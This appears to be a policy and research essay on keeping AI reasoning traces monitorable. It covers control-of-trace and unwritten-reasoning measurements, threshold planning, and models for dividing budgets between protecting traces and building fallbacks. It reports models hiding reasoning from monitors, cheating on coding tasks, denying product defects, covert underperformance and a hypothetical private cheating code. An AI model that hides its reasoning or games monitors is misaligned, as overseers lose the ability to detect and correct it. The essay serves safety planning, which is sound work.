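OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported the first public measurements of this control in March 2026, and the results were reassuring. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing ordinary test questions with instructions about the reasoning trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. They tested 13 reasoning models, which followed the instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of traces. The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instructions, and kept breaking them.

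A model that cannot keep a word out of its trace on request might also struggle to keep a harmful plan out, but the researchers tested whether models followed instructions, not how a model with its own reasons for secrecy would behave. They called the test a "canary eval", meaning an early warning, and said OpenAI would report the scores in future system cards. This gave the company a signpost it could measure repeatedly, though the announcement gave no score at which OpenAI would change its plans.

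Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had far more control over its traces than earlier models. According to its system card, it controlled 60.9 percent of medium-length traces (roughly 1,000 pieces of text), compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The March study had also suggested that further training might help, since one small open model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, Pachocki and 14 co-authors at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase control. Both findings may be right for different models and kinds of training, but a planner who extrapolated from the small model would have expected the problem to shrink.

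### Reasoning without a trace

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning with a time horizon. They give a model problems of varying difficulty, make it answer without written working, and find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They express that difficulty as the time a person would need. A model with a three-minute horizon can solve about half of the problems that take a person three minutes, though it may answer much faster.

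In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, and that the horizon was doubling every nine months. His figures for how long humans take on the problems were rough, because he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later used 43 sets of problems from many fields. It estimated a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

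Both trends pointed to slow change. Greenblatt's trend implied that a leading model would have a horizon of about 7 minutes in September 2026. The Redwood researchers' median forecast was that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. But the UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra's horizon was already 30 minutes in September 2026, though only on mathematics.

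The institute returned to the subject in December. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's blog post, gives the estimates. Without writing out its working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had reached about 6 minutes. An increase from 6 to 40 minutes would take about two years and nine months if the time doubled every year, or about two years if it doubled every nine months.

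These numbers are less precise than they look. The institute warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied Redwood's tests to Astra, but the model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 problem sets it used, which left too few hard problems to show where Astra would start to fail.

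On the short-answer problems, the standard calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of harder problems and assumed Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. They concluded the true figure was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even the bottom of that range is above what they had expected before 2028, but a developer with a 10-minute limit could still have argued about whether Astra had crossed it.

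### Why better training leads to more unwritten reasoning

Some of the warning can come before a reasoning model exists. Developers judge a base model, which has only learned to predict text, by its perplexity on text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *N* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). A model that always gave the correct piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely pieces.

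Pachocki and his co-authors found that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it in a trace. One plausible explanation is that much human writing gives results without the working behind them, so a model can predict the next words better if it does some of that working internally. Some architectural changes also let models do more unwritten reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that unwritten reasoning and control over traces are imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that the two together indicate that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

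In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons, as OpenAI has done. With such a curve, a developer could use a new base model's perplexity to estimate how much the model will be able to reason unseen, before months of further training and testing.

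The curve would not capture every cause. After The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, outsiders suspected that the architecture explained the jump. OpenAI attributed the fall in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence rather than its architecture. The cause affects which shaping action would work. Companies could agree to limit the architecture if it is responsible, but if the cause is ordinary progress, they would have to slow that progress or find training methods that counteract its effect.

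### How much warning the signposts gave

The warnings became clearer as the time left to act on them shrank. In July 2025, 14 months before Astra, Korbak and colleagues cautioned that monitorability "may be fragile", but their warning included no date or number. In March 2026 the control scores looked safe. In May, Taylor, the lead researcher on the UK institute's oversight report, called existing oversight "pretty decent" in a personal comment but suspected that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode".

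The first strong readings came with Astra in September, but the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was too early to tell whether the results would be a trend in future models. By December the evidence was firmer, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

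If a model released in June 2027 broke the trace premise, a developer that had acted on the September readings would have had nine months. By the lead times in the table, that is enough for a training norm and a standby plan, but not for a law or a research programme. A developer that had waited until December for confirmation would have had six months, just enough for the norm. Work on the law would have had to begin by December 2025, before any of the 2026 readings, and the three-year research programme by June 2024, before even the vague warning of July 2025.

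### Failed or only weakened?

These readings measure abilities that could cause the premise to fail, but the premise is about how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, so none of them shows that it has failed. A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes is also much smaller than many plans a developer would worry about. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The institute also found that models struggle to leave something out of a trace tens of thousands of words long.

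However, the premise has weakened because models can now do more without leaving a trace and have more control over the traces they leave. The institute's researchers see no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. A stricter premise, such as "no model will be able to do half an hour's mathematical reasoning unseen before 2028", has probably already failed.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's final output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose traces researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. One model had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had learned to hide it from a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents.

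This is evidence that a decline need not be permanent, but none of the three models had lost monitorability for the main reason OpenAI identified, which is that a model becomes intelligent enough not to need a reasoning trace. The method also lets the content of traces affect the reward, so a developer with a strict norm against training on them would have to make an exception to use it.

### Fixing thresholds in advance

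A developer that hasn't set a threshold for acting can grow more concerned with each new measurement and still change nothing. Astra's system card said that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave OpenAI much less confident in its monitoring, but that warning doesn't commit the company to a particular response.

The threshold must leave enough time for the action it triggers. Suppose a developer decides that its plan will no longer be safe once models can do *H* minutes' worth of unseen reasoning. If this time horizon doubles every *d* months and an action takes *L* months, the developer must start it when the horizon reaches *H* × 2^(−*L*/*d*). The table uses *H* = 60 minutes, again for illustration.

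| Action | Months needed | Start when the horizon reaches (doubling every 12 months) | Start when the horizon reaches (doubling every 9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a standby plan | 2 | 53 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Company norm | 6 | 42 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Disclosure law | 18 | 21 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Research programme | 36 | 7.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

At the faster rate, the research programme should have begun at around the level Greenblatt measured in December 2025. At 40 minutes, work on the law should already have started, and work on the norm should start now. There seems to be some time left to prepare the standby plan, but only if progress is smooth. Another jump as large as the one from 6 to 40 minutes would take the next model far beyond an hour, so the developer should have the plan ready before releasing that model.

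When test results are ambiguous, developers need more than one threshold for acting. A response that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as running extra tests, can follow a single worrying result. A more demanding response might require two independent tests of the same model to agree. Waiting for results from a second model would strengthen the evidence, but the developer would first have to train that model and perhaps release it. On the control test, a threshold of 10 percent for medium-length traces would have triggered a response to GPT-5.6 Sol, one model before Astra.

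A developer should also set a threshold for the monitor's actual performance, since the premise is about that performance. OpenAI scores monitorability by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 90 percent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 20 percent of good behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so a developer cannot raise the score just by making the monitor flag more behaviour.

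But the combined score can stay the same while the catch rate falls. A monitor that catches 90 percent of misbehaviour and clears 60 percent of good behaviour scores 0.54, as does one that catches 60 percent and clears 90 percent. The first wastes reviewers' time on false alarms, while the second misses four in ten cases of misbehaviour. The threshold should also include a minimum catch rate.

Perplexity could provide an earlier threshold that several companies share. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument for using it to compare developers and inform common safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures even though competitors can use them to judge its progress. For a common threshold to be meaningful, companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text in the same way.

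Models could become more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with the same perplexity have still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, mainly through later stages of training. The estimate concerns general ability and may not apply to the leading closed models, but it suggests that a perplexity threshold should prompt direct tests of monitorability and not replace them.

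A developer could combine these signposts in a written rule:

> When a new base model's perplexity predicts a time horizon above 30 minutes, we will test its unwritten reasoning and our monitor's performance before using the model inside the company. If two independent tests put the horizon above 45 minutes, or the monitor's catch rate falls below 90 percent, the head of security will withdraw the model from sensitive work within seven days. The model can return when a monitor that does not read reasoning traces catches 90 percent of staged sabotage.

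The numbers are again invented, but the rule specifies the measurements, the response, the deadline, the person responsible and what would end the restriction. Staff may be more willing to impose a restriction if they know how it can end. The tests will need harder problems before models master the existing ones, and some problems should stay secret so that they don't end up in training data. The AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so a developer will sometimes have good reason to revise a threshold. It should do so before testing the next model, when nobody yet knows which threshold would allow the release.

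## How each kind of action can undermine the other

Even an affordable, well-timed hedge can do harm if it weakens a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues illustrate this with a wild animal. Someone who meets one should stand firm and look fierce. This is shaping, because it may prevent an attack. Backing away is hedging, because it gives the person a head start if the animal attacks, but it may also provoke an attack.

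Preparing for unreadable reasoning traces could make developers less likely to keep traces readable. A hedge like this might signal that a company expects traces to become unreadable, give other companies an excuse to stop keeping them readable, or weaken the company's own reason to do so.

### How hedging can weaken shaping

Hedging could undermine shaping by changing what rival companies expect. If a leading developer announced a large programme for monitoring latent reasoning, its rivals might think that it expected reasoning traces to become unreadable, or that it was building a latent-reasoning model itself. Suppose a rival will keep its own traces readable only while it thinks the other companies are at least two-thirds likely to do the same. An announcement that lowered its estimate from 70 to 60 percent would lead it to stop, even though no other company had done so yet.

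The news about Astra's architecture raised a similar fear of a race to abandon readable traces. Mowshowitz (2026) shared this fear in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. It concerned beliefs about a product, and there is no documented case of a hedge starting such a race.

A hedge can also give companies an excuse to stop producing readable traces. If researchers publish a tool that translates latent reasoning into text, a company that wants to save computing power can argue that it no longer needs the traces. The Frontier Model Forum's norm even allows for this, since its request that developers prefer architectures that write out long reasoning applies only until other methods provide similar insight. Little is lost if the tool is as good as a trace, but each company may decide that for itself, under commercial pressure, and accept a tool that is worse.

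Finally, hedging may change the hedger's incentives. A company that depends entirely on traces loses its main safeguard if they deteriorate, so it has a strong reason to look for mistakes in its training. A company with good probes and action monitors has less to lose and may assign fewer people to that search. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver takes less care after buying insurance.

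### Anthropic's low reliance on traces

One case partly tests the moral hazard argument. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Greenblatt and his co-author observed that Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview did not rely much on readable traces, and concluded that protecting traces had not been a top priority for the company. They thought Anthropic took more care over the central parts of its safety plan, so they did not treat the accidental grading of traces as typical of its work.

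Anthropic wrote in the report that it had little confidence that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. It assessed the training process mainly through other evidence, such as monitoring the training data and experience with earlier models. It made the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview leaves a subject out of its trace, it probably cannot use the trace to reason about that subject step by step. To check whether the traces had hidden meanings, Anthropic replaced them with paraphrases, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well.

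The case fits the argument, because Anthropic had other evidence to rely on and did not catch an error that an easy check would probably have found. But it cannot show that the other evidence caused the neglect. Anthropic justified its low confidence by citing studies in which models left important information out of their traces. A company that doubts a premise may rely on it less and protect it less even without a hedge. Greenblatt and his co-author also guessed that the cause might be many groups building training tasks in parallel, with nobody directly responsible for keeping traces away from the graders.

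OpenAI's experience counts against a simple version of the argument, because having more to lose did not stop the company from exposing traces to graders. Redwood Research recounts that an automated system built by OpenAI detected the mistake, and having more to lose may explain why OpenAI built it. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI then kept its policy against grading traces and promised better internal processes.

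Anthropic tightened its controls too. Webull, an online broker that publishes financial news, reported Anthropic's estimate that traces had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7 percent of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The new controls were meant to bring this below 0.1 percent. So a company that relies little on traces can still decide to protect them, although outside criticism may have influenced Anthropic.

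Evidence from two companies and a handful of mistakes supports only the modest conclusion that a company may neglect a premise not central to its safety case. A better test would follow one company over time to see whether it put less work into protecting traces after it gained a reliable fallback.

### When a strict norm blocks preparation

Shaping can also interfere with hedging. A ban on latent-reasoning models with no exception for research would deprive researchers of the small models they use to test their decoding tools. A ban on all training that involves traces would rule out training meant to make them more informative. OpenAI may want to use such training itself. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI was exploring responses to the model's lower monitorability, including training methods that encourage monitorability without giving the model a reason to hide its reasoning.

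Bakker and Anwar's method is of this kind. It aims to make each trace a good guide to the output that follows it. The model attempts a task several times, producing a trace and an output each time. For each output, the method compares *p*, the output's probability given its own trace, with *q*, its average probability across all the traces for that task. The reward is log(*p*/*q*) divided by the length of the output.

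Suppose one of four traces describes a way to cheat, and the model then cheats. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three, the average is 0.3, and the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3 is about 0.98. If all four traces were so vague that the output had a probability of 0.3 after each, the logarithm would be zero and the model would get no reward.

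No monitor scores the traces, so this reward does not depend on whether they look innocent and gives the model no feedback about how to evade a monitor. The method gives the most informative quarter of traces for each task the same reward, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given trace. Without that penalty, the model could increase its reward by inventing a private code, such as writing "carefully" whenever it was about to cheat.

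The results varied across the three models whose traces researchers had deliberately damaged:

- An AI judge rated the traces of the model that had learned to shorten its reasoning as less complete and harder to follow than before. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost score while keeping 80 percent of the saving in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 percent.
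- The model that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor cheated on 86 percent of its programming tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the extra training it cheated 27 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 37 percent.
- The model trained on artificial documents answered customers' questions and had learned to deny that products were defective. The documents also described a monitor and threatened the model with shutdown. They contained no examples of hidden reasoning, but the model learned to hide its reasoning anyway. The extra training cut its denials from 56 to 25 percent and raised the share of deceptive answers that the monitor caught from 40 to 93 percent.

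In the programming experiment, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of programs to about 17 percent, mainly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that occurred. The share of correct programs rose from 11 to 49 percent. The training made the model more likely to write traces that already led it to correct code.

Longer traces explain little of this improvement. When Bakker and Anwar rewarded the programming model just for writing more, the monitor caught only 4 percent of the cheating. However, the same reward was competitive with their method on the model that had learned to shorten its reasoning.

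The method also helped a small model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of safety tests, monitors became better at predicting from a partial trace whether the final response would be safe. Probes also improved, so the same training might support a hedge. But those probes read the model's internal activity while it wrote a trace, so the result does not show that they would work on a model that writes none.

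A trace can also contain a lot of information about the output without revealing what a monitor needs to know. For example, it might reveal how long a program will be but not whether the program cheats. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), proved that a trace must contain information about the output for a monitor to benefit from it, but that this information does not guarantee a benefit.

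Bakker and Anwar have not shown whether the gains would survive further training or a model that adapts to evade monitoring. The method would also be expensive to extend to AI agents that take many steps.

A developer could allow this kind of training by narrowing its norm. "No reward may depend on whether a trace looks acceptable" would forbid penalizing traces that mention cheating but allow Bakker and Anwar's method. This rule is harder to enforce, because a developer could describe ordinary grading as monitorability training. The developer should publish how it calculates the reward and test the result with monitors that played no part in developing the method.

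### False confidence

A successful campaign to protect traces could persuade people that they no longer need a hedge. If every leading developer stopped grading traces, and auditors confirmed it, regulators might assume that the traces were trustworthy. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that they could be wrong, because training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can spill over and make its traces look safe too. Each output also depends on the trace before it, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. The researchers found two changes to training that reduced the problem without sacrificing performance.

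Anwar and colleagues also found that models could learn to obscure their reasoning even when only their answers affected the reward. In one test environment, a faulty grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. Models could earn rewards by exploiting this fault, and their traces became a poorer guide to their answers.

Improving traces could also create false confidence. Bakker and Anwar warn that a model might do well on monitorability tests and still produce traces that fail under a different monitor or in real use. They recommend keeping other safeguards. Korbak and colleagues had likewise asked developers to invest in trace monitoring alongside existing safety methods.

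Mowshowitz argued in September that OpenAI was relying on traces without a promising backup plan. Astra's system card cited traces as evidence that the model was aligned, but also reported that the model's traces had become less revealing. The criticism is partly fair. OpenAI was increasing its investment in other methods, and its monitors also read Astra's actions, which Mowshowitz himself said should usually reveal the most destructive behaviour. But actions are a much weaker guide to whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI's results suggested that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to do this covertly.

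### Secrecy, delay and going without a hedge

If a hedge might weaken shaping, Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners either develop it in absolute secrecy or avoid developing it openly until signposts show that shaping is failing.

Secrecy suits an army better than it suits AI safety, which depends on outside criticism. Redwood Research could suggest a better check for Anthropic's graders only because Anthropic had disclosed its mistake. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released many of OpenAI's tests, which other developers could not use if the company had kept them private. A secret fallback also would not help a rival's customers if the rival's traces became unreadable first. If the secret leaks, rivals may take the concealment as stronger evidence that the developer expects failure than an open announcement would have been.

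Some narrow secrecy is still sensible. The customer-service model learned to hide its reasoning after training on documents about a monitor, so published descriptions of monitors might have the same effect if developers train models on them. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping such documents out of their training data, and they can withhold the exact rules of a monitor already in use. They can do both without hiding that they are working on a fallback.

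Delaying a hedge works when the hedge takes weeks, such as restricting access to a model. It works poorly for research that takes years, or for recording traces and internal activity side by side.

A developer could deliberately do without a hedge. With no fallback, it would have much more to lose if traces became unreadable, so its promise to protect them would be more believable and might put more pressure on other companies to do the same. But if its monitoring failed, it would also endanger customers and members of the public who never agreed to the risk. The pressure might not keep traces useful for monitoring either, because traces can become less informative as models get larger, even if every company keeps its promises.

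### Hedging without backing away

Someone facing a wild animal can look for the nearest exit while standing still. A developer can do something similar by attaching a conditional commitment to its hedge:

> We are developing monitors that work without reasoning traces. We will not release a model that does most of its reasoning internally until one of these monitors catches at least as much staged sabotage as our trace monitor caught in 2026. An outside evaluator must confirm the result. If the evaluator finds that a leading rival has released such a model without passing this test, we will review our commitment publicly within 60 days.

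The details are invented. Rivals can see from the first two sentences that the company is preparing for failure without planning to cause it. The required result makes it harder for the company to use a weak tool as an excuse. A rumour about a rival would not trigger the review, so false reports would be less likely to start a race.

The commitment still has gaps. A company could move towards latent reasoning in small steps and argue each time that its model does most of its reasoning in text. The outside evaluator would need enough access to both companies' models. A company could also break its promise unless a contract or law enforced it.

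Developers can also favour hedges that don't make it easier for others to abandon readable traces. Detailed logs and incident response plans help after a failure but do little to make latent reasoning more attractive. Confining latent-reasoning models to sealed systems makes them less profitable. A tool that translates latent reasoning is more likely to encourage the use of such models, but it may also be the only one of these hedges that reveals their intentions. Researchers should therefore publish the tool's error rates and known blind spots with it, to make it harder for companies to present the tool as a full replacement for traces.

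Separate teams within a company could reduce moral hazard. One team would be responsible for keeping traces readable and could stop any training run that exposes traces to graders. Another would assume that traces had already failed and build safeguards that don't depend on them. The first team would still have to meet its targets if the second succeeded. A small organization may not have enough people for both teams, and executives could still cut the first team's funding once the fallback looks good. A company could make such cuts harder by requiring its board to approve them and publish the reasons.

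## Dividing a budget between shaping and hedging

An organization that has ten researchers and relies on a vulnerable premise must decide how many should protect the premise and how many should prepare for its failure. Dewar and colleagues describe risk as roughly the product of a premise's importance and the probability that it fails, and they use this to decide which premises to examine. The same product can help divide a budget, because shaping lowers the probability of failure and hedging lowers the loss if the premise fails.

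### A small model

The following model is an invented illustration, not an established method. An organization spends *s* units of its budget on shaping and *h* units on hedging, where a unit might be one researcher for a year. The chance that the premise fails is *q*(*s*), and the loss if it fails is *L*(*h*), on a scale where 100 is the loss when nobody has prepared. The organization wants to minimize

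expected loss = *q*(*s*) × *L*(*h*)

Suppose it has 10 units, so *s* + *h* = 10, and its planners guess that

*q* = 0.4 + 0.2e^(−0.5*s*)

*L* = 40 + 60e^(−0.2*h*)

Shaping can lower the chance of failure from 60 percent towards 40 percent but never below it, and the first few units of budget achieve most of the reduction. Hedging takes effect more gradually as spending rises, but it can lower the loss from 100 towards 40.

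| Shaping : hedging | Chance of failure | Loss if the premise fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 10 : 0 | 40.1% | 100 | 40.1 |
| 0 : 10 | 60% | 48.1 | 28.9 |
| 5 : 5 | 41.6% | 62.1 | 25.8 |
| 2.9 : 7.1 | 44.7% | 54.5 | 24.4 |

The best split is about 3 to 7. To find it, consider moving a sliver of the budget from hedging to shaping. This changes the expected loss at the rate *q*′*L* − *qL*′, where *q*′ and *L*′ are the rates at which *q* and *L* change with spending. At the best split the rate is zero, since otherwise the organization could gain by moving money one way or the other. Setting it to zero and dividing by *qL* gives

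*q*′/*q* = *L*′/*L*

The organization should stop moving money between shaping and hedging when one more unit spent on shaping would cut the chance of failure by the same percentage as one more unit spent on hedging would cut the loss. At the best split in the table, both percentages are about 5.3.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, reach the same rule for a chain of three probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that it becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. The risk of extinction is the product of the three, so halving any of them halves the risk, and planners should look for the one they can halve the most times. A catastrophe caused by a large asteroid, for example, would almost certainly become global. Trying to lower the second probability would achieve little, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing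 food supplies.

The rule sometimes favors putting the whole budget into one kind of action. In the model, spending on shaping at first cuts the chance of failure by 17 percent per unit, while spending on hedging at first cuts the loss by 12 percent per unit. An organization with less than about 0.9 units should therefore spend everything on shaping. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise find that funding every layer of defence tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large, so a small group may be right to specialize.

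### How the two kinds of spending affect each other

Each kind of spending lowers the value of the other. The first unit of hedging reduces the loss from 100 to about 89. This lowers the expected loss by 6.5 if the organization has done no shaping, but by only 4.4 after ten units of shaping, because the premise is less likely to fail. Likewise, the first unit of shaping lowers the expected loss by 7.9 if there are no hedges, but by only 3.8 after ten units of hedging. Economists call shaping self-protection and hedging self-insurance, and often treat them as substitutes for this reason.

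A company that has built a good fallback can have a sound reason to spend less on keeping traces readable. An outsider can't tell from the cut alone whether the company has calculated correctly or become careless.

Changing one number can reverse the split. Suppose shaping could push the chance of failure towards 10 percent instead of 40:

*q* = 0.1 + 0.5e^(−0.5*s*)

The chance of failure still starts at 60 percent, but the best split is now about 6.4 to 3.6, with an expected loss of 8.3. Spending everything on hedging would still leave an expected loss of 28.9. The most useful number for planners to estimate is therefore often the floor, the lowest chance of failure that shaping could reach.

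Hedging might also weaken shaping, for instance by giving rivals an excuse to abandon readable traces. Suppose that in the original example each unit of hedging adds 0.02 to the chance of failure. The best split moves from about 3:7 to about 4:6, and the expected loss rises from 24.4 to 31.8. That is a large increase, but giving up hedging altogether would raise the expected loss further, to 40.1. Planners who suspect this interference should subtract the percentage that hedging adds to *q* from the percentage that it takes off *L* before comparing it with shaping. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their analysis but acknowledge that defences can both help and hinder each other.

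### Who controls the premise

The floor depends largely on how much control an organization has over the premise. Dewar and colleagues describe hedging as a way to cope with "a world beyond its control", and organizations differ in what they control.

A frontier lab controls its graders' inputs and its model architectures, so it can make some cheap and effective improvements to its own models. But it can't easily prevent the decline in monitorability that Pachocki and his co-authors expect as models grow more intelligent. A lab acting alone is therefore closer to the original example, with a high floor. It should fund cheap shaping first, such as automatic checks on its graders, and spend most of the remaining budget on hedging.

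The cost of shaping also includes any savings the lab gives up. If it turns down an architecture that would halve its computing costs, the lost savings could be far larger than the salaries of the people who protect the traces. A lab that relies heavily on traces has more to gain from hedging, since a replacement monitor would restore more of what it lost if the traces were lost.

An outside research group has much less control. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report how much step-by-step computation their models can do without writing anything readable. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside the company. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing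 the architecture. Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on trading monitorability for performance, and to reveal roughly what share of its research goes into architectures that could allow more latent reasoning.

Companies can ignore all of this. When *Transformer*, the publication Hashim writes for, asked OpenAI for more detail about Astra's architecture, the company referred it to Pachocki's public post. Greenblatt could only object to the reported change, which he had said might, if true, be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

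Suppose such a group could lower the chance of failure from 60 percent to 55 percent at best, so that *q* = 0.55 + 0.05e^(−0.5*s*), and its hedging worked as well as in the original example. The best split would be about 0.3 units for shaping and 9.7 for hedging. If a unit is one researcher for a year, that leaves roughly four months of one person's time to write a proposal and argue for it. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo similarly recommend that outside researchers develop ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail.

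A group can influence a company without formal authority over it. Anthropic tightened its controls after Redwood Research's staff criticized it for exposing traces to graders, and a well-targeted article may have more effect than another year of building tools. A group with a record of changing companies' behaviour should assume a lower floor than one without that record.

A funder has to look at what the whole field spends. Suppose that, in the original example, other organizations have already spent 1 unit on shaping and 8 on hedging. One more unit of shaping would cut the chance of failure by about 9 percent, while one more unit of hedging would cut the loss by about 4 percent. The funder should put its unit into shaping, even if each group it might support is right to prefer hedging. If the field had neglected hedging instead, the funder should put its unit there. Delaney and Guest, researchers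 at the think tank IAPS, argue more generally in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps.

Before paying, the funder should ask whether the work would go ahead without the grant. If a lab responds to a grant for trace monitoring by moving its own staff to other projects, the total amount of work on trace monitoring hardly changes.

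A government can require every company in its territory to keep traces readable, and it can negotiate with other governments about the rest. This lowers the floor, so a government may be closer to the 6.4 to 3.6 split than a lab or a research group is. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments first build ways to verify that companies comply, since domestic rules and international agreements would both need them. A government that can't pass a law in time, or whose main worry is a foreign developer, has less control than its formal powers suggest. It should also pay for hedges that protect the public and that no company has a reason to buy, such as an emergency team that can respond to an attack by AI agents.

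### Shaping as a shared good

Readable traces are partly a shared good. If one lab spends money to maintain the industry's norms, its rivals benefit too, so each lab is tempted to leave the work to others. Hedges such as probes and access limits mostly protect the lab that installs them.

Suppose five labs in the model each have a budget of 10 units, and shaping can lower the chance of failure towards 10 percent. This time the chance depends on the five labs' average spending on shaping, because traces stay readable only if the whole industry protects them. If the labs choose together, each spends 6.4 units on shaping and has an expected loss of 8.3.

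A lab that chooses independently spends a whole unit on shaping but raises the average by only a fifth of a unit. If each of the five labs chooses the best split for itself given what the others do, each spends about 2.9 units on shaping and 7.1 on hedging, and each has an expected loss of 11.7. With ten labs choosing the same way, each spends only about 0.8 units on shaping, and the expected loss for each rises to 21.6.

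Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. If a lab bears only a tenth of the loss, its *L* is a tenth as large at every level of hedging. Each unit still cuts *L* by the same percentage, so the lab's best split doesn't change, but it has less reason to spend on either kind of action. Making companies liable for the harm they cause could enlarge their safety budgets without moving more of the money into shaping. To move more into shaping, the labs need an agreement or a rule that binds them all.

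Developers' disclosures are consistent with undersupply. Davies and Bearman propose four indicators of monitorability: how natural traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the traces add to detection. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four. This doesn't prove that each was waiting for the others, because measuring the indicators costs money and some results might reveal trade secrets. Ignorance is a less likely explanation in OpenAI's case because, as Constantin points out, OpenAI's Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. After Astra's release, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed that no one knew who was in charge of making sure the right outcome won.

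According to Delaney and colleagues, the remedy depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with the benefit to society. If the tax for keeping traces readable is small, companies may keep a voluntary agreement. A larger tax may require domestic policy, or an international agreement if companies or research would otherwise move abroad. In the model, an effective agreement lets the five labs choose as though they were one organization. The Frontier Model Forum already offers a place to negotiate such an agreement.

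### What the model leaves out

The model multiplies one chance of failure by one loss, which is misleading if both depend on the same events. Suppose a calm future and a race between companies are equally likely. In the calm future, the premise has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the loss if it fails is 30. In the race, the figures are 80 percent and 90. A planner who averages the chances and the losses before multiplying gets 50 percent and 60, for an expected loss of 30. The correct figure is the average of 0.2 × 30 and 0.8 × 90, which is 39.

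This situation is plausible because competitive pressure could both make the premise false and stop companies from paying for the fallback. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list unwillingness to pay for safety among the failures that many alignment techniques may share. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

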